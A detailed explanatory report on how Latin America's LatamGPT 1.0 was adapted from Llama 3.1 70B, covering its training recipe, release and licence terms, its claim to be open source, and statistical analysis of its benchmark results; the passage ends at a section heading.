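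The paper also shows that a "QA blend" may be mostly ordinary text. In Nvidia's first version, only 10% of the blend was question-and-answer examples. If CENIA used the same proportion, its second phase would have about 6 billion tokens of questions and answers, which is much easier to collect or generate than 60 billion.

### The fall from 73% to 63%

The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from the team's own slides. Under the question "What could go wrong?", Florez shows accuracy on MMLU falling from 73% to 63% during continued pretraining. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25%, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

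The starting MMLU score of 73% is lower than the 79.3% vgaraujov cites for the Llama 3.1 70B base model. The team may have used a different form of the test, with fewer worked examples in the prompt, or it may have taken its first measurement after some training, in which case the full loss would be about 16 points. A different test format is the simpler explanation, since MMLU scores often shift by several points with the wording of the prompt.

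Lost knowledge may not explain all of the drop in the MMLU score. MMLU is in English, and after weeks of training mostly on Spanish and Portuguese, a model may do worse on English questions about facts it could still give in Spanish. Running a Spanish version of the test before and after training would help separate lost knowledge from weaker English. The slides also do not report a gain on regional questions from the same run, so it is hard to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

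### Three learning rates and the replay of science text

The team then compared runs at three learning rates: 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. The highest is two-thirds of the peak rate in Llama's original training, and the lowest is close to the rate that Nvidia's rule would give.

With Adam, the learning rate is roughly the distance a weight moves in one step. Adam divides the running average of past gradients by the square root of the running average of their squares, so a weight with large gradients moves about as far as one with small gradients. If every move went in the same direction, a weight of 0.02 could double in 200 steps at a rate of 1e-4, but would need 20,000 steps at 1e-6. The slides' figures for Llama's original training, 15 trillion tokens in 3.75 million steps, imply 4 million tokens per step. At that batch size, a run of 300 billion tokens has 75,000 steps. In practice most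 moves partly cancel each other, but the highest rate still lets the model drift much further from Meta's original weights.

The slides label the two runs at lower rates "STEM Memory Replay", which means that the team mixed in text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This was a sensible choice, because about 42% of Meta's training data was mathematics, reasoning and code, and a corpus of books, theses, parliamentary records and regional web pages has much less of these. Many of MMLU's subjects are also scientific. However, replay mainly protects the abilities that the added text exercises, so science text would do less to preserve the model's knowledge of other MMLU subjects, such as American law or world history.

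The run at 1e-4 has no replay label. If it used no replay, a smaller loss in the other runs could come from the lower learning rate, the science text or both. A fourth run, at 1e-4 with replay or at 1e-5 without it, would have separated the two effects. At full length, each run would have used about as much compute as the final training, so the team probably kept them short.

Other projects have better evidence that replay works. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024) adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Basque and added 500,000 random English documents to limit forgetting. An early version of the smallest model, trained without the English text, got 23.7% on a Basque reading test with four options per question, slightly worse than guessing. The version trained with English scored 13 points higher, most likely because the English text preserved a general ability to pick up a task from examples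 in the prompt.

Developers with access to a model's original training data can go further and reuse some of it. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese based on EuroLLM, an open European model with 9 billion parameters. Its developers kept the 40-billion-token mixture from the last phase of EuroLLM's pretraining and added new text, including 60 billion tokens with better coverage of code. CENIA could not do this with Llama because it did not have Llama's original training data.

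Replay also has limits. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, compared models given specialised text (chemistry, mathematical proofs and music notation) only in later training with models that had 1% to 5% of it in their original pretraining. Early exposure improved results and reduced forgetting at every amount of replay the company tried. The models were much smaller than Llama, with around a billion parameters, and Datology AI has a commercial interest in careful data selection. If the finding holds at larger scale, the best time to add Latin American text was during Meta's original training, which CENIA could not influence. That training did include some Latin American text, so the disadvantage should be smaller than for a completely new subject.

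### What is known about the final run

The Hugging Face model card does not give the learning rate, the size of the two blends or the amount of replay. It is also unclear whether the fall from 73% to 63% applies to the released model or was a problem in an early trial that the team later corrected. The team was at least trying to correct it, since the slides next describe runs with lower learning rates and replay.

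Without this information, it is unclear how much of the 297-billion-token corpus is about Latin America. If the total includes the replayed science text and a general blend similar to Llama's original data, the regional portion is smaller, perhaps much smaller. The card describes the corpus as regional data, which suggests that most of it is regional, but the two-phase plan gives some reason for doubt. In the slides, Florez recommends a data mixture similar to the original one to limit forgetting, and such a mixture would contain a lot of general text.

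Outside tests point to some forgetting in the released model. vgaraujov found that it scored about 16 points below Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on a Spanish MMLU-style test. He suspects that continued pretraining caused the gap, because instruction tuning normally raises such scores a little. Meta's instruction-tuned version, for example, scores 83.6% on MMLU, compared with 79.3% for the base model. He stresses that this is only a hypothesis, because CENIA has not published the checkpoint between continued pretraining and instruction tuning.

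Differences in instruction tuning may also explain part of the gap. Meta's instruction tuning took several rounds and a great deal of data, and a smaller effort by another team may well lower scores instead of raising them. However, the team's own measurement shows a large loss during continued pretraining, before any instruction tuning. Continued pretraining therefore probably caused a substantial part of the gap, but not necessarily all of it.

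### Comparison with Swallow and Latxa

The closest match to Latam-GPT is Llama 3.3 Swallow, a Japanese model from the Institute of Science Tokyo. ZenML's *Training a 70B Japanese Large Language Model with Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) describes continued pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 314 billion tokens of mainly Japanese text. Swallow has the same number of parameters as Latam-GPT, its continued pretraining used only 6% more text, and the institute also used Amazon's cloud.

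Swallow's training took 16 days on 256 H100 processors, which works out to 38% of their peak speed. At the same rate, LatamGPT's 297 billion tokens would take 15 days on 256 H200s, which supports the estimate of two to three weeks.

According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Training Llama 3.3 Swallow*, the finished model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Japanese tasks. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, but beating it is still a clear success for a public institute. The result shows that 300 billion tokens are enough to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama competitive in a chosen language. The headline results are all for Japanese, so they are little evidence about forgetting.

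Etxaniz and colleagues trained the Basque project's model, Latxa, on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque and 0.9 billion of English, so replay made up about 18% of the mixture. They went through it about twice, for a total of 10 billion tokens, a thirtieth of LatamGPT's training. Their highest learning rate was 1e-4, the same as in CENIA's most aggressive run, with a short warmup. A high rate is less dangerous in such a short run because the weights have fewer steps to drift.

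The 70-billion-parameter model's average score across seven tests in Basque rose from 35.9% to 61.1%. Guessing would score 30.7%. Its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 62.5% on trivia questions, many of them about the Basque Country, and from 24.2%, about the level of guessing, to 60.7% on questions from official language exams.

CENIA could not expect gains as large as Latxa's. Etxaniz and colleagues report that Basque makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl and Spanish 4.6%, about 130 times as much. Llama 2 could barely read Basque, so much of Latxa's improvement came from learning the language, which helped on every test in Basque. Llama 3.1 already had good Spanish and Portuguese, so CENIA could mainly add regional knowledge, which affects only some questions. Because CENIA had less to gain and still risked weakening the model's older abilities, a low learning rate suits Latam-GPT better than it would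 have suited Latxa.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Because CENIA had started from Meta's base model, all of LatamGPT's behaviour in conversation had to come from the project's own supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The calculation is nearly the same as in pretraining. Each example consists of a request and a good answer, joined by the markers of the chat template. The model predicts the answer token by token, and the program adjusts the weights to lower the error:

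error = average of −ln p(next answer token, given the request and the answer so far)

Instruction tuning usually leaves the request's tokens out of the average loss, because the model should learn to answer requests rather than write them. The end-of-message marker counts as part of the answer, so the model also learns when to stop.

CENIA has published little about its SFT examples. The Hugging Face card describes them as aimed at following instructions, conversation and language tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and English, but does not give their number, origin or share in each language. Their origin matters for the project's aims. Many developers generate SFT examples with a larger commercial model because it is cheaper, but the tuned model then tends to copy that model's tone and habits, including a rather neutral Spanish. Examples written by people in the region would better reflect local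 usage but cost far more.

The sizes and percentages in the *AMALIA Technical Report* imply that AMALIA's SFT set had about 3.2 billion tokens, some of them synthetic. If CENIA used a similar amount, SFT took about 1% of the computation of continued pretraining, so it is the part of the model that takes the least computation to redo. Other groups could run their own SFT from the intermediate checkpoint, for example to build a version for schools or courts, without first having to undo CENIA's choices.

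SFT can also cause forgetting, because it trains the model further on a narrow kind of text. It uses little text, so the risk is usually lower than in continued pretraining, but poor examples can still lower scores. For instance, training on short answers without working can make a model worse at mathematics.

### The missing preference stage

Florez's slides list a third stage, "Alignment (DPO)". DPO stands for direct preference optimization. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. For each pair, the program lowers this error:

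error = −ln σ(β × [ln(g / g₀) − ln(b / b₀)])

Here g and b are the model's probabilities for the good and bad answers, and g₀ and b₀ are its probabilities for them before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, often about 0.1, sets how strongly the stage holds the model to its earlier behaviour. At the start the bracket is zero and the error is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad, the bracket becomes 1.39 and, with β = 0.1, the error falls to 0.626.

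SFT data contains only answers to imitate, while DPO also gives the model examples of what to avoid, such as a fluent answer that describes *pastel de choclo* as a dessert, or one that answers a simple question in five paragraphs. Developers often also use this stage to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

LatamGPT 1.0 most likely never went through preference tuning. The model card does not mention such a stage, and in July 2026 the project's LatamGPT page had no DPO version. CENIA has not explained why, but a lack of time, given the delays, and a lack of data are both plausible reasons. Good preference pairs need judgments from people in many countries, since a polite answer in Bogotá may seem stiff in Buenos Aires. Using a foreign model as the judge would be faster, but would bring in that model's preferences.

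Comparable projects have completed the stage. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes Brazilian models that went through continued pretraining, an extension to texts of 128,000 tokens, SFT and preference training. LatamGPT's card mentions neither the extension to longer texts nor preference training. Ai2, an American research institute, built its Tülu 3 models on Llama 3.1 and published separate versions after SFT and after DPO. The model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT* lists each stage's scores side by side, so users can see what each one contributed.

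Without this stage, LatamGPT probably gives less consistent answers and weaker refusals than Meta's own chat version. Its Hugging Face model card leaves safety controls to whoever deploys the model, and recommends filtering requests and answers, monitoring for misuse and having people review important decisions.

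## What was released in February and June 2026, and under which licence

CENIA presented Latam-GPT as an open model on 10 February 2026, but the public could not download it until the end of May. The released version is under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which lets people use it, modify it and build paid services on it for free. The licence's conditions are light for nearly everyone in the region, but they conflict with the best-known definition of open-source AI. CENIA has also published little of the material that outsiders would need to check or repeat the training.

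### The presentation on 10 February

The ceremony took place in the studios of TVN, Chile's public television channel. TVR reported that Soto described the model there as a "technological public good". AFP and IntelliNews called the model "open-source", and IntelliNews also used the term "open-access". Marca Chile used the vaguer phrase "open technology platform".

The model probably could not be downloaded yet, though these reports may have suggested otherwise. Two days after the ceremony, Access Partnership listed the licence terms, the rules for commercial use and "whether model weights are downloadable" among the points to watch. TVR described wider access as the next challenge. On 2 March, Rivero described the model as open-source infrastructure for developers to adapt, not a public chatbot, but developers in general did not get access until almost three months later.

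The main evidence for an earlier release is Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026), which describes the model as released in February "as a base of code, data and files". This conflicts with the LatamGPT page on Hugging Face, which in late July listed the model as about two months old. The article may have repeated the organisers' plans, or it may refer to files that only partners received. IntelliNews named the Chilean firm Digevo as an early commercial user in February, so some companies may have had private access by then.

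Two by-products of the project, neither of which generates text, seem to have been public before the ceremony. The Spanish web collection, red_pajama_es_hq, was on the project's LatamGPT page by December 2024. The text classifier Wayra dates from 2025 (Florez, 2025, *Wayra-Perplexity-Estimator-55M-TensorRT*).

CENIA has not explained why it presented the model so long before releasing it. One plausible reason is that it wanted to present the model before Boric's term ended on 11 March 2026. Latin America Reports described Latam-GPT as one of his government's most ambitious projects. The team may also have needed more time for fine-tuning.

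### The release at the end of May

Florez announced the weights on 1 June, 111 days after the ceremony and three days after the publication date on Featherless.

The download contains the weights after both stages of training, the tokenizer and the chat template. The model card is available in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Anyone may download the weights, and the Hugging Face card lists commercial use among the intended uses, which resolves Access Partnership's questions about access.

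Access Partnership had also asked for statements about the data, safety tests, bias analyses and test results relevant to the region. The card warns that the model may reproduce biases in its training data, but gives no measurements. vgaraujov said he ran his own tests because the weights came without any test scores.

The example code in the surviving copy of the card looks for the model under the account name "latamgpt", but the account is called "latam-gpt". Anyone who pastes the code unchanged may get an error message.

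A smaller model with a similar name has no confirmed connection to the release. According to Featherless' *latamgpt-1b-sft* (2026), a user named manucif published the model, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, on 10 July. It has about a seventieth of LatamGPT 1.0's parameters, and its description does not mention the regional corpus.

### What the project has and has not published

"Open" can refer to many parts of a language model. The table shows what the project had published by early December 2026, according to the public record.

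| Part | Status | Date | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights (LatamGPT 1.0) | Public | 29 May 2026, announced 1 June | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Checkpoint between the two training stages | Absent in July 2026, no sign of it since | None | Meta's licence would apply |
| Training code | Promised, no sign of a release | None | None announced |
| LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 | Promised "soon", no sign of a release | None | None announced |
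| Data catalogue | Promised "soon", no sign of a release | None | None announced |
| Technical report | Promised "soon", no sign of a release | None | None announced |
| CHOCLO question set | Public | By June 2026 | Unclear |
| Trueque question set | Public as a beta with 500 questions | By June 2026 | Unclear |
| Wayra text classifier | Public | 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Spanish web collection | Public | Late 2024 | Unclear |

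In his slides, Florez promised "Open source code, training dataset, and benchmarks", but only the benchmarks seem to have been released. They are two sets of questions about Latin American culture, one machine-generated and one collected from people.

Six months after the model's release, the corpus, the catalogue and the report were still unpublished. TeleSemana noted that the October agreement between CENIA and Microsoft does not specify the terms on which others may obtain, modify or reuse the model. Version 1.0 already has a licence and is unaffected, but the terms for later versions remain open.

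The corpus is the hardest part to publish, because permission to train on a text may not cover republishing it. IntelliNews reported that the training data included private sources. CENIA may have to ask many of its more than 75 partners for new permission, or release only the texts it is allowed to republish. Privacy is another concern, because any personal details left in the corpus would be much easier to find in published text than in a model's weights.

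CENIA could publish the catalogue despite these difficulties, because listing its sources, the amount of text from each and the conditions of use would not require republishing the texts. A university could then check how its theses were used, and readers could see how much of the 297 billion tokens came from the region. Of the missing parts, the catalogue would probably be the most useful for the work required.

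The technical report would matter most to researchers, because it should provide the missing details of the training recipe. For now, the citation requested in the model card is for the download itself.

### The terms of Meta's licence

Anyone who uses the model accepts Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, dated 23 July 2024. CENIA could not have replaced it with a freer licence, because the LatamGPT weights are a modified copy of Meta's. But under the licence, as between CENIA and Meta, CENIA owns its modifications.

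The main clause grants a worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, for research or business, without paying Meta. Unlike some software licences, such as the one for the Linux kernel, it does not require anyone to publish their modifications.

Companies are an exception if their products and those of their affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2024, the month before Llama 3.1 came out. They need separate permission from Meta, which Meta can refuse. A company that passed the limit later does not need this permission. Latin America and the Caribbean have about 660 million inhabitants, so a purely regional service could not have reached the limit. A Chilean subsidiary of Google would exceed it through its parent company.

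Anyone who distributes the model, or offers a product or service that contains it, must display "Built with Llama" prominently. The phrase can go on a website, in the user interface, on an "about" page or in the documentation. Copies of the weights must also come with the text of the licence and a one-line copyright notice.

The name of a derived model must begin with "Llama", which is why CENIA's download is called Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, a compressed version of Meta's chat model, follows the same pattern, as does *Llama-3.1-Tango-70b*, a model for Spanish and English. On a strict reading, the everyday name "LatamGPT" does not comply, but such short names are common. For example, Ai2 calls its own Llama adaptation "Tulu 3" in the text of the model card and uses the long form in the title.

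The naming rule also applies to models trained on Llama's "outputs or results", even if they contain none of Meta's weights. That may include Wayra, whose name does not begin with "Llama". The team trained it to imitate a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the only Llama 3 model of that size belongs to version 3.2, whose licence has the same rule. Lawyers could argue about whether a score counts as an output, but the wording is broad. If Llama wrote some of the synthetic text in the corpus, anyone who trains a new model on that text and publishes it may also have to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

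The licence incorporates a separate use policy that lists banned purposes. Many are crimes in most countries, such as fraud and writing malicious software, but others are lawful, including military uses and operating critical infrastructure. The policy also bans the unauthorised practice of law or medicine, and presenting the model's output as a person's work.

Press coverage of Latam-GPT has largely ignored the licence's clauses on termination and lawsuits. Meta can cancel the licence only if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. A user who sues anyone on the grounds that Llama or its output infringes the user's rights loses the licence on the day of filing. For example, a newspaper that gave its archive to Latam-GPT and later sued Meta for training Llama on its articles without permission would lose the right to use the model it had helped to build. Californian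 courts decide disputes about the licence under Californian law. These terms slightly weaken the claim to technological sovereignty, although most users will never encounter them.

### What a ministry and a company would have to do

Suppose Peru's education ministry fine-tunes LatamGPT on the national curriculum to draft lesson plans. If only the ministry's staff use the model, the ministry is probably not distributing it or making it available to others, so the duties on notices and names should not apply. The ministry would still have to follow the use policy and Peruvian law, including rules on pupils' personal data.

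If the ministry then opens the tool to teachers through a public website, it must display "Built with Llama" there and give its version a suitable name, such as Llama-Amauta-70B. (*Amauta* is Quechua for a teacher or wise person.) If it sends the weights to its counterpart in Bolivia, it must include the licence and the copyright notice. It does not have to give the weights to anyone or publish the lesson plans it used for training.

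The ministry's lawyers might find the general terms harder to accept than these duties. The licence requires users to protect Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model, and a public body may not have the authority to accept an open-ended liability under foreign law. The LatamGPT card, which is separate from the licence, lists education as a field where nobody should use the model without additional controls. In practice, a teacher should check each lesson plan before it reaches a class.

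The use policy would bar a defence ministry from using the model for military purposes. Meta has announced exceptions for the United States and several of its allies, but for no Latin American country.

A company in Bogotá could fine-tune Latam-GPT to answer passengers' questions and charge airlines for each conversation without owing Meta a fee. It would have to check that neither it nor an affiliate had exceeded the limit of 700 million users, which is easy for a local firm but matters if a large technology group owns it. IntelliNews reported that Digevo was building a similar service.

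The company must display "Built with Llama", but it can do so in its documentation rather than in every chat with passengers. The naming rule applies to the model, not the commercial product, so the company could sell a service called "Asistente Cóndor" that runs on a model called Llama-Condor-70B. The assistant must not pretend to be a human employee.

A company that supplies the model to run on an airline's own servers has to include the licence and the copyright notice with the weights. If the assistant promises a refund that the airline does not offer, Meta and CENIA are unlikely to pay, because Meta's licence excludes any warranty and LatamGPT's card leaves safeguards to whoever deploys the model.

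### Whether "open source" is the right term

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published a definition of open-source AI, which requires that everyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also provide the parameters, the full code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not always have to publish the data itself.

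| Requirement | LatamGPT 1.0 | Whether CENIA could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose without asking permission | Not met, because of the user limit and the use policy | No, since Meta sets the terms |
| Detailed description of all training data | Not met for either the regional text or Meta's | Only for its own corpus |
| Full training code under an open licence | Not met | Only for its own stages |
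| Parameters under terms the OSI accepts | Public, but under Meta's licence | No |

LatamGPT 1.0 therefore fails the definition. It would still fail if CENIA published everything it has promised, because CENIA cannot change Meta's terms or list the sources of Meta's training data. In the model card for its own Llama adaptation, Ai2 treats the size and composition of that data as unknown, although Meta has described both broadly.

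In 2023 the OSI also stated that Meta's licence for Llama 2 was not open source, because it restricts commercial use for some users and bans certain purposes. It said the same of the later versions in 2025, and the Llama 3.1 licence contains both restrictions. *Qué es Llama* (Blanco, 2026), a guide from an Argentine web-hosting company, makes the same point about Llama 4.

Many people nevertheless use the term for models like this one. Inversor Latam's *Zuckerberg defiende los modelos de IA de código abierto* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still defending "open source" AI models in September 2026. Meta rejected the OSI's definition when it came out, arguing that open-source AI has no single definition and that the older ones do not suit such complex systems. Meta benefits from this position because the label attracts developers, but it has a point about the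 complexity. A programmer can read and change the source code of ordinary software, but nobody can read 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear what should count as the "source" of a language model. Some free-software advocates instead consider the OSI's definition too lax, because it does not require developers to publish all the training data.

The better argument for the looser usage is practical. Most people in the region would otherwise use a commercial chatbot whose weights they cannot obtain. With LatamGPT, they can get the weights for free, change the model, run it on their own machines and sell the result. Rivero expects this to help most in areas where companies see little profit, such as the preservation of Indigenous languages, local farming and municipal services. Those projects would have far fewer users than the limit of 700 million, and the use policy would rarely restrict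 them.

Even so, the project has released less than the term "open source" suggests. Forbes México's *¿Qué es la IA de código abierto?* (2026), an explanation for general readers, links the label to whether all the information about how a model works is public. Readers who understand the term that way would expect LatamGPT's training data and code to be public, but they are not.

European institutions have used the term "open source" inconsistently. *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (Linna, 2026) appeared on the website of the European Commission's Open Source Observatory. Yet the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act do not treat a licence as open source if its restrictions depend on the number of users. A developer who relied on the headline could wrongly expect the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

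The difference between open source and open weights would matter most in public purchasing. If a government tender required an OSI-approved licence, LatamGPT 1.0 would not qualify.

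## How the model scores on regional and general tests

LatamGPT 1.0 answers slightly more questions about Latin America correctly than Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, but does much worse on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests that Vladimir Araujo, a researcher who writes the vgaraujov blog, ran in June 2026, soon after the model's release. CENIA has published two sets of questions about the region, CHOCLO and Trueque, but no full table of its own results.

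### How CENIA made CHOCLO and Trueque

CHOCLO has 104,847 questions about food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures. CENIA generated them automatically from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as links between entries. According to Florez's slides, the team built a network of these links around popular entries related to Latin America and turned it into questions and answers.

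Suppose Wikidata lists Chile as the country of origin of pastel de choclo. A program can turn that fact into the question "¿De qué país es originario el pastel de choclo?" and store "Chile" as the reference answer. A harder question could ask for the name of the dish's meat filling, with "pino" as the reference answer.

The slides give the size of CHOCLO as "200K questions and answers", about twice the published number. The team may have discarded half of the questions, or it may have counted each question and each answer separately, for a total of 209,694.

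This method covers many topics with little work, but nobody can check 100,000 items by hand. Some reference answers are probably wrong or out of date, and others may be only one of several correct answers. For example, if a question asks which country eats *humitas*, a dish common to much of the Andes, and the reference answer is Bolivia, a model that names Ecuador gets no credit. These flaws lower every model's score, so a perfect model would probably score less than 100%.

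Trueque, whose name means "barter", came from people. For six months the project collected questions and answers from Latin American users of its chat site, Copuchat (*copucha* is Chilean slang for gossip). It then cleaned and filtered them. The slides put the total at 2,000, of which the first public beta contains 500. An item of this type might ask what someone in Buenos Aires means by "nos vemos", with the reference answer that it is a friendly goodbye and not a firm plan to meet. (This example is also invented.)

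Trueque should be closer to what people in the region want to ask. But the users of one project's chat site are not a representative sample of Latin America, and Chileans may well be overrepresented among them.

### How a language model marks the answers

Both tests require the model to answer in its own words, so a program cannot score the answers as it would multiple-choice ones. CHOCLO's own scoring method combines three measures. The first counts the words the answer shares with a reference answer. The second converts both texts into vectors and measures how close they are in meaning. The third uses an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether the answer matches the reference.

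The first two measures can badly misjudge factual answers. If the reference for Peru's independence day is "28 de julio" and a model answers "29 de julio", two of the three words match and the vectors will be very similar, but the answer is wrong. "El día de las Fiestas Patrias" (the national holiday) may be an acceptable answer, but it shares hardly any words with the reference. A judge that reads the question, the reference and the answer together can handle both cases better.

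Araujo used only the judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, which classified each answer as equivalent to the reference or not. The score is the percentage of answers classified as equivalent. CENIA has not fully documented its own judging, so Araujo advises readers to treat his scores as consistent with each other but not as official results.

Some evidence from a different task suggests that such judges can be about as reliable as people. *P3B3* (2026) compared ratings of how European or Brazilian a model's Portuguese was. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance agreement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human annotations at 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the human raters. Checking a fact against a reference should usually be easier than rating a variety of Portuguese, but nobody seems to have compared gpt-5.4-mini's decisions on CHOCLO with human ones.

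Occasional random mistakes by the judge do little harm to a comparison between models, but mistakes that favor one model are more serious. Suppose LatamGPT and Llama each get 39.5% of CHOCLO right, but the judge rejects one in 20 of Llama's correct answers because the fact appears deep in a long paragraph. Llama's score would fall to 37.5%. This 2-point gap is almost exactly the one Araujo found. Having people check a few hundred answers from each model would show whether this happened.

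### Araujo's results

Araujo compared LatamGPT with three other instruction-following models, using only Spanish-language tests. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is Meta's chat model, built from the same base as LatamGPT. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B are less than half LatamGPT's size and about two years newer than its base. He turned off the mode that lets Gemma and Qwen reason at length before answering, which probably lowered their scores on difficult questions.

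Araujo knows some of the people behind the project and calls himself a "friendly critic". In 2021 he co-authored a paper with Álvaro Soto, who was CENIA's director when the project presented the model. Many of Araujo's results are unflattering to Latam-GPT, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The regional results, as the percentage of answers the judge accepted, were:

| Test | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
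|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, all 104,847 questions | **39.5** | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| CHOCLO, easy | **59.8** | 57.1 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
| CHOCLO, intermediate | **33.9** | 32.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| CHOCLO, hard | **24.9** | 23.6 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Trueque, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | **67.0** | 46.0 |

LatamGPT ranks first at every level of CHOCLO, but the judge rejected about 60% of its answers, so it is not a reliable reference on the region. On Trueque, it scores well below Gemma.

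There is no standard set of Spanish tests for general ability, so Araujo put together his own from public ones. *La Leaderboard* (2025) had already presented an open ranking for Spanish and the other official languages of Spain, but developers do not all report results on the same Spanish tests, whereas they often do for English.

| Test | Questions | Worked examples in the prompt | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
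|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | 5 | 45.81 | 61.48 | **82.86** | 77.82 |
| MGSM | 250 | 8 | 78.80 | 88.80 | **90.80** | 86.80 |
| EQ-Bench | 168 | 0 | 68.95 | 75.35 | **78.06** | 77.70 |
| HeadQA | 2,742 | 0 | 51.17 | 50.40 | 20.97 | **52.04** |

MMLU-ProX is a harder, multilingual version of MMLU, with up to ten options per question. In MGSM, the model solves school mathematics problems and writes out its working in Spanish before answering. HeadQA consists of questions from exams for healthcare jobs in Spain. Scores on these three tests are percentages of correct answers. In EQ-Bench, the model rates how strongly the people in a short dialogue feel certain emotions, and the test has its own scale up to 100.

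Gemma's HeadQA score almost certainly comes from a fault in the testing. Araujo ran that test three times and got about 21% each time, which is worse than random guessing. He ran every other test once.

### How much of the difference could be chance

A test contains only some of the questions that people could ask about a subject, and another set of the same kind would give slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a score that is a share of correct answers, p, on n questions, it is

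standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the difference between two models, the usual formula is

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If two models are equally good, chance alone produces a difference of more than about two standard errors only one time in 20.

On CHOCLO, LatamGPT leads Llama by 1.9 percentage points, nearly nine times the standard error of the difference (0.21 points). LatamGPT's score has a standard error of √(0.395 × 0.605 / 104,847), or 0.15 points, and Llama's is almost the same. On Trueque, which has only 500 questions, LatamGPT leads by 2.6 points, or 13 questions (271 correct answers against 258). This lead is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points for each score.

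| Test | LatamGPT's score minus Llama's (points) | Standard error (points) | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | +1.9 | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Trueque | +2.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-ProX | −15.7 | 0.64 | 24 |
| MGSM | −10.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| HeadQA | +0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The lead on CHOCLO and the deficits on MMLU-ProX and MGSM are therefore too large to be due to chance. On Trueque and HeadQA, the two models are effectively tied. The formula does not apply to EQ-Bench, which gives graded marks instead of counting right answers, so it is unclear how much of the 6.4-point deficit is due to chance. Gemma's 12.8-point lead over Latam-GPT on Trueque is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

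Because the models answered the same questions, a more exact method is to compare them only on questions that one got right and the other got wrong. This makes little difference to these conclusions. A lead of 13 questions on Trueque would then pass the usual threshold only if there were no more than about 43 such questions among the 500. Two models from the same base should agree often, but probably not on more than 90% of open questions.

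The standard error for CHOCLO may be too low, because its questions may not be independent of each other. The overall scores match the simple average of the three difficulty levels, so each level must contain about a third of the questions. The total is also divisible by three, which would fit a design with one easy, one intermediate and one hard question per subject. A model whose training data didn't cover a subject would then often get all three wrong. In the worst case, this would raise the standard error of the difference to 0.37 points, and the lead would still be five times that.

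Expanding Trueque to all 2,000 questions the project collected would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.6 points by the simple formula. A lead of 2.6 points would still fall slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the more exact method might well be precise enough to determine whether the lead is real.

### What the lead on CHOCLO consists of

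Araujo argues that Gemma and Qwen do badly on CHOCLO because their training data lacked the relevant facts, and that LatamGPT learned them from the regional corpus. The scores of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which was not trained on CENIA's corpus, support only a small part of this argument. Llama already leads Gemma by 6.3 points and Qwen by 10.5, while LatamGPT leads them by 8.2 and 12.4. About 80% of LatamGPT's advantage over these newer models was therefore already present in Llama.

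Size is a likely reason, since a model with 70 billion parameters can usually store more rare facts than one with about 30 billion. Newer training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but reasoning helps little with recall questions, such as naming the filling of a pie.

The remaining 1.9 points correspond to about 2,000 of almost 105,000 questions, which means Latam-GPT corrected a net 3% or so of Llama's errors. If the training also made the model forget some regional facts or get worse at answering questions in general, the model learned more from the corpus than the 1.9 points suggest.

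The lead is also largest on the easy questions, at 2.7 points, and smallest on the hard ones, at 1.3. One might have expected a corpus of rare documents to help most with obscure facts. Perhaps the corpus mainly reinforced facts that Llama had partly learned, but the hard questions may also count as hard only because they were badly worded or had several correct answers.

Gemma got two-thirds of Trueque right, which also suggests that the newer models do not simply lack knowledge of the region. Araujo's explanation is that broader questions from people favour a stronger general model, while regional data matter more for the obscure facts in CHOCLO. This is plausible, but Gemma's more recent training data may also help with questions about current events, and a judge may prefer its clearer explanations. It is hard to choose between these possibilities without a breakdown of Trueque by subject.

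### What CHOCLO measures if models train on Wikipedia

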